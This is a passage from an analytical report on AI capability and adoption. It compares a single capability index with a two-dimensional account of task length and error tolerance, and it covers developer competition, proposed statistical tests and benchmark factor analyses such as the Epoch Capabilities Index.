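Here k is large when there is a lot of existing business to win and customers switch easily. In the driving-like sector of the invented example, z creates more value than y. But suppose customers there choose suppliers only by how long a task the system can handle, so that β_H is 1 and β_F is 0. If k is 5, the left side is (2 + 5) / 8 = 0.875, which is above the cutoff, so the developer chooses y.

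The paper's conclusion that this motive moves the cutoff without removing the reversal holds only while the motive is moderate. The paper uses the same customer weights for every sector, so as k grows, the left side approaches β_H / β_F in all of them. Developers would then choose the same project for every sector, even though capability has two dimensions. The reversal would persist under strong competition only if customers in different sectors weighted those dimensions differently, which seems plausible for programmers and hospitals.

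Competition for customers also affects whether developers race, meaning they invest partly because a rival does. Suppose two developers share a market, market share follows a logistic curve, and the leader has 62%. If both make equal improvements, the leader keeps its 62%, but if only the follower improves, the leader drops to 38%. So when the follower invests, investing saves the leader about 24 percentage points. If the follower does nothing, the same investment takes the leader from 62% to 82%, a gain of about 20 points. The leader therefore has more reason to invest when the follower does.

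These figures are reversed for the follower, so it has less reason to invest when the leader does. Two evenly matched developers each gain about 23 points from investing, whether or not the other invests. This is consistent with Aghion and colleagues' finding that evenly matched firms invest more than leaders, because evenly matched developers may spend heavily even if little of that spending is a response to each other.

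### When a lead grows and when it only holds customers

A developer with more customers also collects more data on how its system succeeds and fails, and can use that data to improve it. Rivals meanwhile catch up by copying or by making their own advances. In *The Task Frontier Race*, the lead x, measured by how much more appealing the leading system is, changes from one period to the next according to

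x_next = (1 − ρ) × x + χ × M × (2σ(x) − 1)

where ρ is the fraction of the lead that rivals close each period, M is the size of the market, and χ is how much each unit of business adds to a system's appeal. The leader's market share is σ(x), so the last bracket is the difference between the two developers' shares. A small lead grows if

2 × χ × M × σ′(0) > ρ

where σ′(0) is how strongly market share responds when the two systems are equally appealing. This is the tipping condition.

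With a standard logistic share curve, σ′(0) is 0.25. If rivals close 30% of the lead each period, the market tips only if χ × M is above 0.6. When χ × M is 0.4, a lead of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.09 in the next period. When χ × M is 0.8, the lead grows to about 0.11 and keeps growing until the leader has roughly 89% of the market, where rivals' catching up offsets the leader's gain from data.

The value of χ depends on how much developers can learn from each use. A failed coding attempt can come with an error message and, later, the corrected program. A wrong medical decision may go unnoticed for months, and the law may prevent a developer from using the patient's records. According to the paper, data should therefore help most in error-tolerant tasks. Driving might be an exception, since cars can record near misses that harm nobody.

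A market can tip without AI becoming able to do more. Suppose usage data makes one shopping assistant slightly more reliable than its rival at searches that both already handle well. Customers may move to it, but the improvement makes few new valuable tasks possible because few lie near the system's limits. The paper calls this pure lock-in. Usage data can also expand what AI can do without tipping the market, if rivals catch up quickly. The model leaves out more familiar kinds of lock-in, such as long contracts and the cost of switching suppliers.

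### Five predictions

*The Task Frontier Race* makes five predictions about competition between developers. Two involve distillation, which means training a cheaper system on the successful work of a more expensive one.

1. Open or low-cost systems should catch up fastest on long, error-tolerant tasks, where tools, tests and retries give useful feedback.
2. The best base models should keep a larger price advantage in error-intolerant work, unless a reliable outside check makes the work more tolerant.
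3. Having many users should help most when their use produces good data on successes and failures, and a large volume of text alone should help less.
4. Distillation should make successful workflows cheaper before it closes the gap in reliability.
5. One company should be most likely to pull ahead across the board where its base model, agent system, usage data and distillation all strengthen each other.

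The predictions about prices follow from the rule that a buyer should choose the cheaper system when it saves more money than the buyer loses through its lower success rate. Suppose a task is worth $50, and the cheaper system costs $2 less per attempt but succeeds 90% of the time instead of 93%. The lower success rate costs the buyer $1.50 on average, so the cheaper system is the better buy. If each failure also did $1,000 of harm, the lower success rate would cost $31.50, and the buyer should choose the more reliable system. The paper's formula leaves out such harm, so it understates how much a higher success rate can be worth.

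The predictions also conflict with each other. Cheap systems should catch up fastest on long, error-tolerant tasks, but those tasks also produce the best data, which should help whoever has the most customers. The theory doesn't settle whether a market like coding should spread out among cheap suppliers or concentrate around a leader, because that depends on how fast rivals catch up compared with how much the leader learns. The paper's predictions for drug discovery are similarly unclear. One company should pull ahead most easily in tasks that are both long and error-intolerant, but usage data should be less helpful where failures are hidden or catastrophic.

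### Investing in capability and accuracy together

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, model a firm that uses AI and can pay separately to widen the range of tasks the AI does and to lower its error rate. The firm is a customer deciding how to deploy AI, and it has no rivals. The model defines capability as the difficulty of the hardest task the AI can do, not the length of a chain of dependent steps.

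When AI takes over a share r of the work, workers still have to check its output and redo whatever is wrong. The share of worker time the firm saves is

r × (1 − t_v − h × t_r)

where t_v is the time needed to check a task, t_r is the time needed to redo it, both as fractions of the time to do it by hand, and h is now the AI's error rate. If redoing a task takes 80% of the original time, cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% saves 8% of the time on each task the AI does. That is 2% of all worker time if AI does a quarter of the work, and 6% if it does three-quarters. Accuracy is therefore worth more to a firm that uses AI widely, and wider use is worth more when the AI is accurate.

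In Xu and colleagues' numerical examples, making one kind of improvement cheaper can lead the firm to spend more on both kinds, which would work against specialisation. If developers' investments in length and reliability reinforce each other as strongly, developers may improve both together in many sectors, and their budgets could look as though they were pursuing one general capability.

The two improvements still have different cost curves. The cost of capability rises with its square, while the cost of accuracy rises in proportion to 1/h, so each extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much as the one before. Karpathy assumed in his "march of nines" that each nine takes roughly the same amount of work. Xu and colleagues chose their accuracy curve to reflect the view that developers can never eliminate errors completely, rather than estimating it from data.

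They also try a version in which the error rate falls as capability rises, so that one number describes the technology. Most of their conclusions about how firms organise work still hold. One that changes is about AI that answers workers' questions in place of senior experts. When range and error rate are separate, widening the range of such AI after a firm has adopted it doesn't change how much knowledge the firm wants its workers to have. When the two are linked, a wider range also brings fewer errors, so the firm hires less knowledgeable workers. A single index gives much the same results as two capabilities in most of the model, but it makes this effect look like a result of greater capability when better accuracy causes it.

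Developers could also specialise for reasons unrelated to sectors. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that divide their investment among several capabilities, such as mathematics, coding and science, and differ in how well they turn money into improvements. It finds that leading systems have become closer in overall performance but kept different strengths. This fits a race in several dimensions, but a developer may favour coding because its researchers are good at it.

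To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each sector is willing to pay for. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates six AI providers whose customers give different weights to six capabilities. No survey yet measures these weights directly, so the paper sets them by judgement, based on evidence about how people in each profession use AI and what worries them about it. Researchers could start to measure B_H and B_F by asking hospitals or software firms to choose between a system that handles longer tasks and one that makes fewer errors, though the answers would also depend on how well respondents can judge either capability.

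## What a single-index model rules out, and tests that could refute it

Every version of a single-index model gives each AI system one number, but some versions put tighter limits on how success on each task can depend on that number. Fewer results could refute the versions with looser limits.

### Three versions, from strict to loose

The strictest version is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* gives its equation for people and exam questions. For AI systems and tasks it would be

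ln(p / (1 − p)) = q − d

where p is the chance of success, q is the system's capability and d is the task's difficulty. A task that is one unit harder lowers every system's log-odds by one, so the difference in log-odds between two tasks must be the same for every system. *Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice* describes the same property in people, whom researchers can compare without regard to which questions they used.

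Here is an invented example that breaks this rule:

| System | Long, error-tolerant tasks | Short, error-intolerant tasks | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 1.79 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The two differences should be equal, but they are 1.79 apart. Statisticians call this gap an interaction.

A looser version gives each task its own slope, because some tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others. The difference between two tasks can then vary across systems, but the gaps between systems must keep the same proportions on every task. If system C leads D by twice as much on coding as on driving, D must also lead E by twice as much on coding as on driving. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) fits this version to the answers of 29 language models on a difficult exam.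 *Refactor Analysis* (2026) states the general idea in terms of a table with a row for each system and a column for each task. Multiplying one number per row by one number per column should approximately reproduce the whole table.

In the loosest single-index model, success on each task can follow any curve that rises with capability. The only remaining restriction is that two systems can't swap rank between tasks, apart from noise. A and B do swap, so if their scores are exact, no single-index model fits them. If B had scored 60% and 30%, its difference in log-odds would have been 1.25. That would still contradict the Rasch model, but A would lead on both kinds of task, so a looser single-index model would fit.

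Psychologists have often inferred that people use two separate mental processes when an experimental change affected one task more than another. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes argue in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* that much of this evidence disappears under more realistic assumptions about how performance depends on an underlying process.

A swap also doesn't show what the extra dimension is. System A might do better on the long tasks because they are about software, which it knows well. For the two-dimensional account to hold, the same swap must appear across several subjects, and tasks with equal length and error tolerance must rank systems the same way. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines a related limitation of the original time horizon, which came from software and research tasks. A single index can still fit if horizons are shorter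 in some fields for every system, but not if the order of the systems changes from field to field. Even then, length and error tolerance might not be the reason for the change.

### How much data a swap requires

Medical researchers look for the same pattern when one treatment might be better for women and another for men. *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* describes a test that starts by assuming the same treatment is better for both sexes. Researchers can reject that assumption only with convincing evidence that one treatment is better for women and the other is better for men. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* reports that two common tests for such reversals are biased and not very powerful.

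Suppose systems A and B each make 50 independent attempts at each kind of task, and their true success rates are those in the table. A standard test would detect the interaction about 83% of the time. A stricter test, which requires A to be clearly ahead on long tasks and clearly behind on short ones, would detect the swap only about 47% of the time, or 84% with 100 attempts at each kind of task. If the systems differed by 5 percentage points instead of 20, the stricter test would need around 1,700 attempts per system on each kind of task to have an 80% chance of detecting the swap.

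In practice, attempts are rarely independent. We learn less from ten runs of one task than from one run of each of ten tasks, and a few unusual tasks can produce a swap by themselves. Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2019), in *A hierarchical Bayesian state trace analysis for assessing monotonicity*, developed a test for psychology experiments that separates out the effects of particular people, items and trials. A comparison of AI systems would need a similar way to separate out the effects of particular systems and tasks.

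Comparing many systems will also turn up swaps by luck, since 29 systems make 406 pairs. To account for this, Sharma and colleagues simulated 29 models that differed in only one ability. On average, the exam's subject labels still seemed to explain 3.1% of the variation in the main patterns of simulated answers. They therefore counted a result as evidence of separate abilities only if the labels explained more than 4.2%, which happened in fewer than one in twenty simulations.

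### When every system improves along the same path

Tasks may require two capabilities and still produce no swaps, even in perfect data. Suppose AI systems gain 1 unit of length capability and 0.5 units of reliability each year, starting from zero. Coding requires 3 units of length and 1 of reliability, while driving requires 1 of length and 2.5 of reliability. AI can then code from year 3 and drive from year 5. A single index that counts years, with thresholds of 3 for coding and 5 for driving, fits these data perfectly.

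This works for any number of tasks, since each has one point on the path where AI becomes good enough. More releases from the same path won't expose the mistake. A system with 2 units of length and 3 of reliability would expose it, because that system could drive but not code, while the single index implies that any system that can drive can also code.

Psychologists know this problem from state-trace analysis, in which they plot performance on one task against performance on another. If only one hidden variable matters, the points should follow a single rising curve. But a single curve doesn't show that there is only one variable, because two variables that move together also produce one. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber) describes the method as a way to find how many variables are varying across tasks, so a capability that moves in step with another isn't counted separately.

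*Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* (Liu and Jia, 2022) shows that whether one curve fits the data can depend on which scores are compared. In the experiment, 49 Chinese students studied upright and upside-down pictures of Asian faces, white faces and cars. When Liu and Jia plotted recognition of one kind of picture against another, one curve fit each of the three pairs. One curve no longer fit when they plotted recognition of upright pictures against upside-down ones in the same data, which implied at least two hidden variables.

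Language models plausibly lie close to one path. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesises that their shared training on predicting internet text dominates their performance on many different tests. Researchers who want to test the single index therefore have to find or build systems off the path.

One test is to compare systems that score equally on the index but differ in their tools, retries or base model. A and B both average 60% across the two kinds of task, so a leaderboard that used this average would rate them equal. Any single-index model would then have to predict a tie on each kind of task, and a clear difference on either would refute it. Showing such a difference takes less data than showing a swap. Researchers should match the systems on one set of tasks and compare them on another, or luck in the matching will look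 like a difference in ability.

To show that a tool can make two models swap ranks, a test has to compare a weaker model that has the tool with a stronger model that doesn't. Comparing the same model with and without the tool can't show a swap if the tool never does harm, because the model with the tool is then at least as good on every task. Suppose a small model gets 90% of steps right and has two retries per step, while a large model gets 99% right and has none. If the small model notices all its mistakes and each attempt is independent, it completes a 20-step task 98% of the time, compared with 82% for the large model. On a single irreversible step, where retries are useless, the large model succeeds 99% of the time and the small model 90%.

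This swap refutes a single index for complete AI products, which are what firms adopt, but not for base models, because the large model might win on every task if both models had retries. Before the test, researchers have to decide whether retries belong to the system or to the task. Otherwise, a defender of the single index can reclassify them after seeing the result.

### Separating task length from error tolerance

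*The Task Frontier Race* proposes an experiment with two families of tasks. In the length family, researchers vary the number of dependent steps but hold fixed the checker, the number of retries and the tolerated failure rate. In the error family, they hold the number of steps fixed and vary the number of retries, how visible mistakes are, or the tolerated failure rate. They then fit the success equation to the results to estimate each system's two capabilities. According to the paper, adding dependent steps changes a task's horizon but not its fragility.

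That conflicts with the paper's own formula for p*, in which longer chains need more reliable steps. With 5% tolerated failure, no retries and a logistic curve, going from 10 steps to 100 raises both fragility and the horizon, log n, by about 2.3 units. With two retries per step, fragility rises by only about 0.9.

To correct this, researchers have to hold the required per-step reliability fixed, which they could do by tolerating more failure on longer tasks. Requiring 99.95% reliability per step allows a failure rate of about 0.5% for 10 steps, 5% for 100 steps and 40% for 1,000. A system that meets these standards on short tasks but not on long ones has some problem with length beyond the usual accumulation of errors.

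Changing the tolerated failure rate changes whether a system's success rate is good enough, but not the success rate itself, which is what the success equation uses. A test could avoid this problem by giving systems the same 100 steps both as a chain, where each step uses the previous result, and as a batch of unrelated steps. To complete either form, a system would have to get every step right. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and length has no effect of its own, it should complete either form about 90% of the time. If it completes the batch 90% of the time but the chain only 70%, dependence between steps probably caused the difference.

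The main confounder is that later steps in a chain may be harder in themselves, for instance because the system has to read more before taking them. Researchers could check this by giving systems a late step with a correct summary of everything before it. Very strict error tolerances are also hard to test, because researchers would need about three million attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million attempts. Experiments are therefore much better suited to varying retries and the visibility of errors than to testing the standards of driving or aviation directly.

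The experiment also needs systems whose two capabilities did not improve together. In a series of models that gain both together, each task would have a single threshold even if the task families separated the capabilities perfectly. The strongest evidence against a single index would be two systems whose ranking reverses because one loses less performance as chains get longer and the other loses less as retries disappear.

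### Forecasting the order of adoption

To test the accounts on adoption, researchers could measure the length and error tolerance of many tasks that few firms have yet given to AI, publish each account's predicted order of adoption, and later compare it with the actual order. Coding and driving should be excluded because the two-dimensional account uses them as examples, and their outcomes were already known when it was written.

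Only pairs of tasks on which the accounts disagree are informative. Suppose the two-dimensional account is right about 70% of such pairs. With 20 independent pairs, it would have only about a 42% chance of predicting at least 15 correctly, the number needed to do convincingly better than guessing. With 50 independent pairs, which require a hundred different tasks, the probability of a convincing result rises to around 86%. Dozens of pairs that share tasks and come from a few sectors would provide much less information.

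If adding error tolerance improves the forecast, that would refute a model that ranks tasks by length alone, such as Tadepalli's. It would not refute all single-index models, because a model with one capability measure can include error tolerance in its thresholds. The main confounders are other differences between tasks that affect adoption, such as wages or regulation. If error-intolerant tasks also tend to face more regulation, error tolerance would improve the forecast even if it did not itself affect adoption.

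A test also needs to fix its forecasting method in advance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether several factors predict an AI system's score on a hidden test better than a single index does. The study set its hypotheses and thresholds beforehand but not the type of prediction method, and the answer depended on that type. Linear methods favoured several factors, while tree-based methods favoured one index.

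### Testing whether sectors value the same mix

Another test uses records of how much each sector buys from different AI systems. Researchers would measure each system's length capability and reliability, then estimate how strongly each sector's purchases respond to each capability. This gives a table of coefficients with a row per sector and a column per capability.

If buyers in every sector care about one index built from the two capabilities, every row must be a multiple of every other row. For example, coding might respond by 8 to length and 4 to reliability, and driving by 4 and 2. Driving then responds half as much as coding to each capability, but the ratio of the two responses is the same in both sectors. Such a table has rank one. The invented example used earlier to illustrate the race reversal had rows of 8 and 4 for coding and 2 and 8 for driving. Neither row is a multiple of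 the other, so the table has rank two, and no single index built from these capabilities fits both sectors.

Estimated rows are never exact multiples of each other, so econometricians test whether the departure is larger than chance would produce. Kleibergen and Paap base their test on the table's singular values, which measure how much each separate pattern contributes. Robin and Smith (1995), in *Tests of Rank*, give a step-by-step procedure for estimating the rank. For AI, tests should start by assuming that the rank is at most one, since purchases might respond to neither capability, which would make the rank zero. Chen (2018), in *Improved Inference on the Rank of a Matrix*, shows that tests which assume a rank of exactly one can reject too often when the true rank is zero.

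Labour economists have asked a similar question about workers. In the simplest model of wages, each worker has a single quantity of skill, and pay equals that quantity times its price. A richer model gives each worker several skills, which employers have to hire as a bundle. In *The Importance of Bundling in a Gorman-Lancaster Model of Earnings*, Heckman and Scheinkman (1987) tested and rejected the hypothesis that each skill has the same price in every sector of the US economy.

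Heckman (2016), in *Wage Equations Part 1*, explains how to allow for skills that nobody recorded. The method uses the pay of people who stay in one sector for several years. Their pay in some years stands in for the missing skills, and their pay in other years is used to correct for errors in that substitute. This takes at least three years of data for one unrecorded skill and five for two. Researchers could do much the same with repeated sales records for AI systems whose capabilities they can't fully measure.

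Unequal prices alone don't refute a single index, though. If coding pays 8 and 4 for the two capabilities and driving pays 4 and 2, prices differ between sectors, but the ratio is 2 to 1 in both, so the table still has rank one. The test for AI therefore has to compare price ratios across sectors. A closer precedent is *The Schooling Quality-Earnings Relationship*, in which Heckman, Layne-Farrar and Todd tested and rejected the simple model where a worker has one quantity of skill.

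Tests on AI data would probably have low statistical power. If the two capabilities have a correlation of 0.95 across the systems on sale, researchers need about ten times as many observations to estimate each coefficient with the same precision as if the capabilities were uncorrelated. *Statistical tests and estimators of the rank of a matrix* (Camba-Méndez and Kapetanios, 2008) compares several rank tests and finds merits in all of them, but none can make up for a lack of variation among the systems.

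The main confounder is the stage of adoption. A sector that has just begun to use AI may respond to different improvements from one that has used it for years. If researchers combine data from several years, two sectors that follow the same path at different times could seem to respond to different mixes of improvements. Researchers would need to compare sectors at the same stage or allow the coefficients to change over time.

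### Changing the checks while the model stays the same

An event study compares outcomes before and after a change, relative to similar places where the change didn't happen. Suppose some hospitals introduce software that catches dangerous doses before they reach patients, but keep the same AI model. The two-dimensional account predicts that these hospitals will use AI more for dosing, but not much more for tasks such as writing letters. A single-index model with thresholds based only on length predicts no such difference.

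A single-index model could explain the new check's effect as a lower threshold for dosing. A change in which system works best would be stronger evidence against the model, because lowering the threshold helps weaker systems but can't move them ahead of stronger ones. Suppose system A has a 90% chance of handling a task's length but only a 30% chance of being reliable enough, while B's chances are 60% and 80%. B succeeds 48% of the time and A only 27%. If a new check raises A's chance of being reliable enough to 80%, the same improvement in log-odds raises B's to 97%. A now succeeds 72% of the time and B 58%.

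The researchers would need to measure how often each system succeeds, or compare systems with the same price, because a cheaper system might outsell a better one once the check made both good enough. The other main confounder is timing. Hospitals may buy checking software because they already plan to use more AI, in which case usage would have risen anyway. Introducing the software at different hospitals at different times, in random order, would solve this.

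A test's statistical power depends more on how many separate places change their rules than on how many people work there. If one sector out of 20 changes its rules, it has a one in 20 chance of showing the largest rise in AI use even if the change has no effect. Surveying another million workers in those sectors wouldn't lower that chance. Hospitals or firms that each adopt a check at a different time could provide far more comparisons than national laws, which change rarely and for everyone at once.

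### Asking each sector to rank the same projects

The race reversal gives another test. Researchers would measure how much a length-oriented project and an equally costly reliability-oriented one are worth in several sectors. *The Task Frontier Race* says its theory would be refuted if the direction of investment doesn't follow the ratio of the boundary values, or if a single index predicts adoption and investment just as well without letting a project's effect vary by sector.

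Developers' budgets are poor data for this because they rarely show which projects a company rejected. A developer could instead randomly offer customers one of two upgraded versions of the same system and record how much more work each customer gave it. The controlled task families would show how much each upgrade raised length capability and reliability. If programmers clearly gained more from the length upgrade and clinics from the reliability upgrade, the single index would fail at least for that pair of projects.

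The main confounder is that an upgrade may amount to a different product in each sector. A tool for longer tasks might connect to programmers' software but not to a hospital's records, and so raise capability in only one of the sectors. As in the medical trials, statistical power is limited because the difference has to be clear in both sectors. A company with thousands of business customers might be able to detect this, but outside researchers who see only a few large investments could not.

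### Could regulation and other costs explain the same pattern?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can adapt, and that safety concerns make this especially slow in high-stakes uses. A similar explanation could account for most of the contrast between coding and driving without a second capability. Self-driving cars need permits, and someone has to pay for accidents. In medicine, patient records are hard to obtain, and a hospital's old software may not work with a new AI system. A single-index model that adjusts for these obstacles in each sector could predict slow adoption in all the same sectors as a model with a second capability.

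The objection is hard to answer partly because these costs depend on error tolerance. Governments regulate dosing because mistakes can kill people. A supporter of the two-dimensional account could therefore count regulation as part of a task's fragility, but that would make the account as flexible as the single index they criticise. The account makes a definite prediction only if researchers measure error tolerance from the task itself, for example by checking whether someone can undo a mistake, and record regulation separately.

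Each rival explanation suggests its own comparison:

| Explanation | Comparison that would separate it from error tolerance |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Tasks in the same profession, under the same rules, where some mistakes are reversible and others aren't |
| Liability | A legal change in who pays for mistakes, while the mistakes and the checks stay the same |
| Data access | A trial in which every system receives the same records |
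| Integration costs | Two models that a firm can switch between in software it already uses |

If AI use in medicine rose sharply after developers agreed to pay for mistakes, while the systems and error checks stayed the same, liability would explain at least part of the earlier delay. If use rose after hospitals added a way to catch errors, while liability stayed the same, error tolerance would be the better explanation.

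Controlled experiments can rule out all four explanations for a swap in what systems can do, because they involve no regulators or old databases. But they can't show that firms adopt AI for the same reasons. Event studies examine adoption directly, and are persuasive if only one thing changes. Forecasts of adoption order answer the objection only if they include regulation and the other costs as competing predictors.

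The rank test can account for some effects of regulation but not others. A permit fee that is the same for every AI system doesn't affect how buyers respond to each capability, so the test can allow for it with a separate baseline for each sector. But a law that requires very high reliability in one sector makes buyers there value reliability more, which could give the table rank two. A single index would still fail to predict what buyers choose, but changing the law might remove the difference between sectors.

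### Why four sectors aren't enough

Discussions of this topic often use the same four examples: coding, driving, medicine and science. If we know only the order in which they adopted AI, there are 24 possible orders. Neither account predicted its order in advance. If one had, it would have had a one in 24 chance of being right by luck, or one in six if we also accepted orders with two neighbours swapped.

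A single-index model with free thresholds can fit any order of sectors after the fact, but with so few sectors, rival models can too. A statistical model with a baseline and separate effects for task length, error tolerance and regulation has four adjustable numbers, which can usually fit four observations exactly. The data would then give no reason to prefer either model.

Investment choices are no more informative in such small numbers. If developers in each of four sectors chose between the same two projects by tossing a coin, their choices would differ across sectors seven times out of eight. We should therefore expect sectors to have different priorities even if nothing systematic causes the differences.

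We would learn more by dividing the four sectors into tasks than by following them for longer, because their laws, customers and typical mistakes change slowly. Programmers write throwaway scripts but also change databases that they can't restore. Doctors write letters that a colleague can correct but also choose doses that take effect at once. If AI spread to the reversible tasks first within many professions, differences in law or culture between sectors could not easily explain the pattern.

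## Statistical studies of benchmark scores

Four sectors are too few to distinguish between the two accounts, but there are many benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and public leaderboards list hundreds of AI systems with their scores on a dozen or more benchmarks. If one number describes how capable a system is, it should predict most of that system's scores.

The methods for testing whether a single factor underlies benchmark scores come from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor explains why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Researchers who look for such a factor in AI start with a table with a row for each system and a column for each benchmark. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between systems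 as possible. The second accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Factor analysis is similar, but it explains only the variation that benchmarks share.

The size of the first component mostly restates how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation, r, the first component accounts for this share of the total variation:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

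With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the general factor's share of the variance is about 81%. Anything that raises all the correlations will therefore make the general factor look stronger.

Researchers must also decide how many factors to keep. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than a table of random numbers of the same size would usually produce. The choice of rule strongly affects how many factors are found. Zhu recounts that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026 using looser rules on a different set of tests.

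### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with funding from Google DeepMind. They assume that system m's score on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the system's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. This is the kind of single-index model that gives each task its own slope.

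Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of their table was empty. The method can still compare an old system and a new one that have no benchmark in common if a third system shares benchmarks with both.

The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so when a system's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

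The index fits most benchmarks well. Ho and colleagues found that it accounts for 81% of the variation on average among benchmarks with more than 40 scores. They acknowledge that no single number fully describes a system's abilities, and say they chose one for simplicity. On SWE-bench Verified, where systems fix bugs in real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

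These misses could produce the kind of swap that no single-index model allows. But they separate coding from image tasks, rather than long tasks from tasks that tolerate few errors. Some of the scores also come from outside sources that run different systems with different supporting software, so the models may not account for all of the difference.

The number also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes adding 34 of them to build a separate cyber index. Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics and software engineering, but these can't show which field is improving faster in the long run, because the method scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised system may get a low general score despite being very capable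 in its field. A system built only to drive cars wouldn't appear at all, because inclusion requires scores on at least four benchmarks.

### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank AI systems. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks give the same ranking. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, though one paragraph of the write-up swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake. The small gap suggests that a system good at one subject is usually good at others. But the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison doesn't show whether long tasks rank systems differently from tasks that allow few errors.

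The correlations also depend on how far apart the systems' release dates are. Almost any benchmark will rank a system from 2025 above one from 2019. If release date accounts for 60% of the variation in scores on each of two benchmarks, and nothing else connects them, the scores will still have a correlation of 0.6.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much of the general factor comes from scores rising over time. Across five benchmarks, release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores. The first component accounted for 90% of the total variation among 19 systems, and 77% after Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from each benchmark. So systems that scored above the trend for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others too.

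Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from a leaderboard for openly available models. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

These adjustments remove real progress along with the trend, because newer and larger models are better. The shared trend is useful for forecasting which tasks the next systems will be able to do, and for that purpose it supports using a single index. It is less helpful for predicting investment, because two capabilities that have so far risen together would produce the same trend as a single capability.

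Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% for systems released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for those released over the next six months, and to 64% for later ones. But the last figure comes from only four systems. With so few, the first component would account for about 60% of the variation on average even if the four tests were unrelated, so 64% is too imprecise to show how much the factor changed. Older tests also become less informative as the best systems approach full marks. When Krakauer added new systems to the old ones instead of analysing them separately, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

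### One factor or several?

Zhu asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something that other tests miss. The data came from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every system in the same way. The data covered 421 configurations on 12 benchmarks as of July 2026. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

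Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic. GDPval compares the quality of professional work, and Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of tasks done in a computer's command line. In τ²-Bench, a system uses software tools while dealing with a simulated customer, and in τ³-Banking it carries out multi-step banking procedures.

When Zhu extracted three factors from the 12 benchmarks, the first accounted for 74.5% of their common variance. After adjustment for release date, it accounted for 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no drop. Parallel analysis kept only one factor both before and after the adjustment, so by that rule the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

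Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. By this test, three factors were better than one, with a mean squared error 0.037 lower (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1.

Both results can be right because the tests require different amounts of evidence. With only 96 configurations, parallel analysis would keep a second factor if it accounted for at least about 13% of the variation. The second largest pattern in the data accounted for about 8%, which was too small to count as a factor but could still improve predictions. Similarly, people's shirt measurements differ mostly because of overall size, but a tailor who also knows that a customer has long arms can guess the sleeve length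 slightly better.

Zhu obtained this gain with ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its coefficients small, and got almost the same result with another linear method. With the two tree-based methods, using the three factors increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18, several times the size of the linear gain. Decision trees predict by sorting systems into groups, and 96 configurations may be too few to sort reliably on three factors. The tree-based methods were also less accurate than ridge regression when given only the average, which is a reason to trust the linear result more. But because the direction of the effect depends on the method, the result is only modest evidence for several factors.

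The gain also doesn't show that paid work needs a separate capability. Using three factors helped slightly more with the eight other benchmarks, where the average gain was 0.048. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in the data, along with similar benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench Hard. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four economic benchmarks at once.

### What the smaller factors might be

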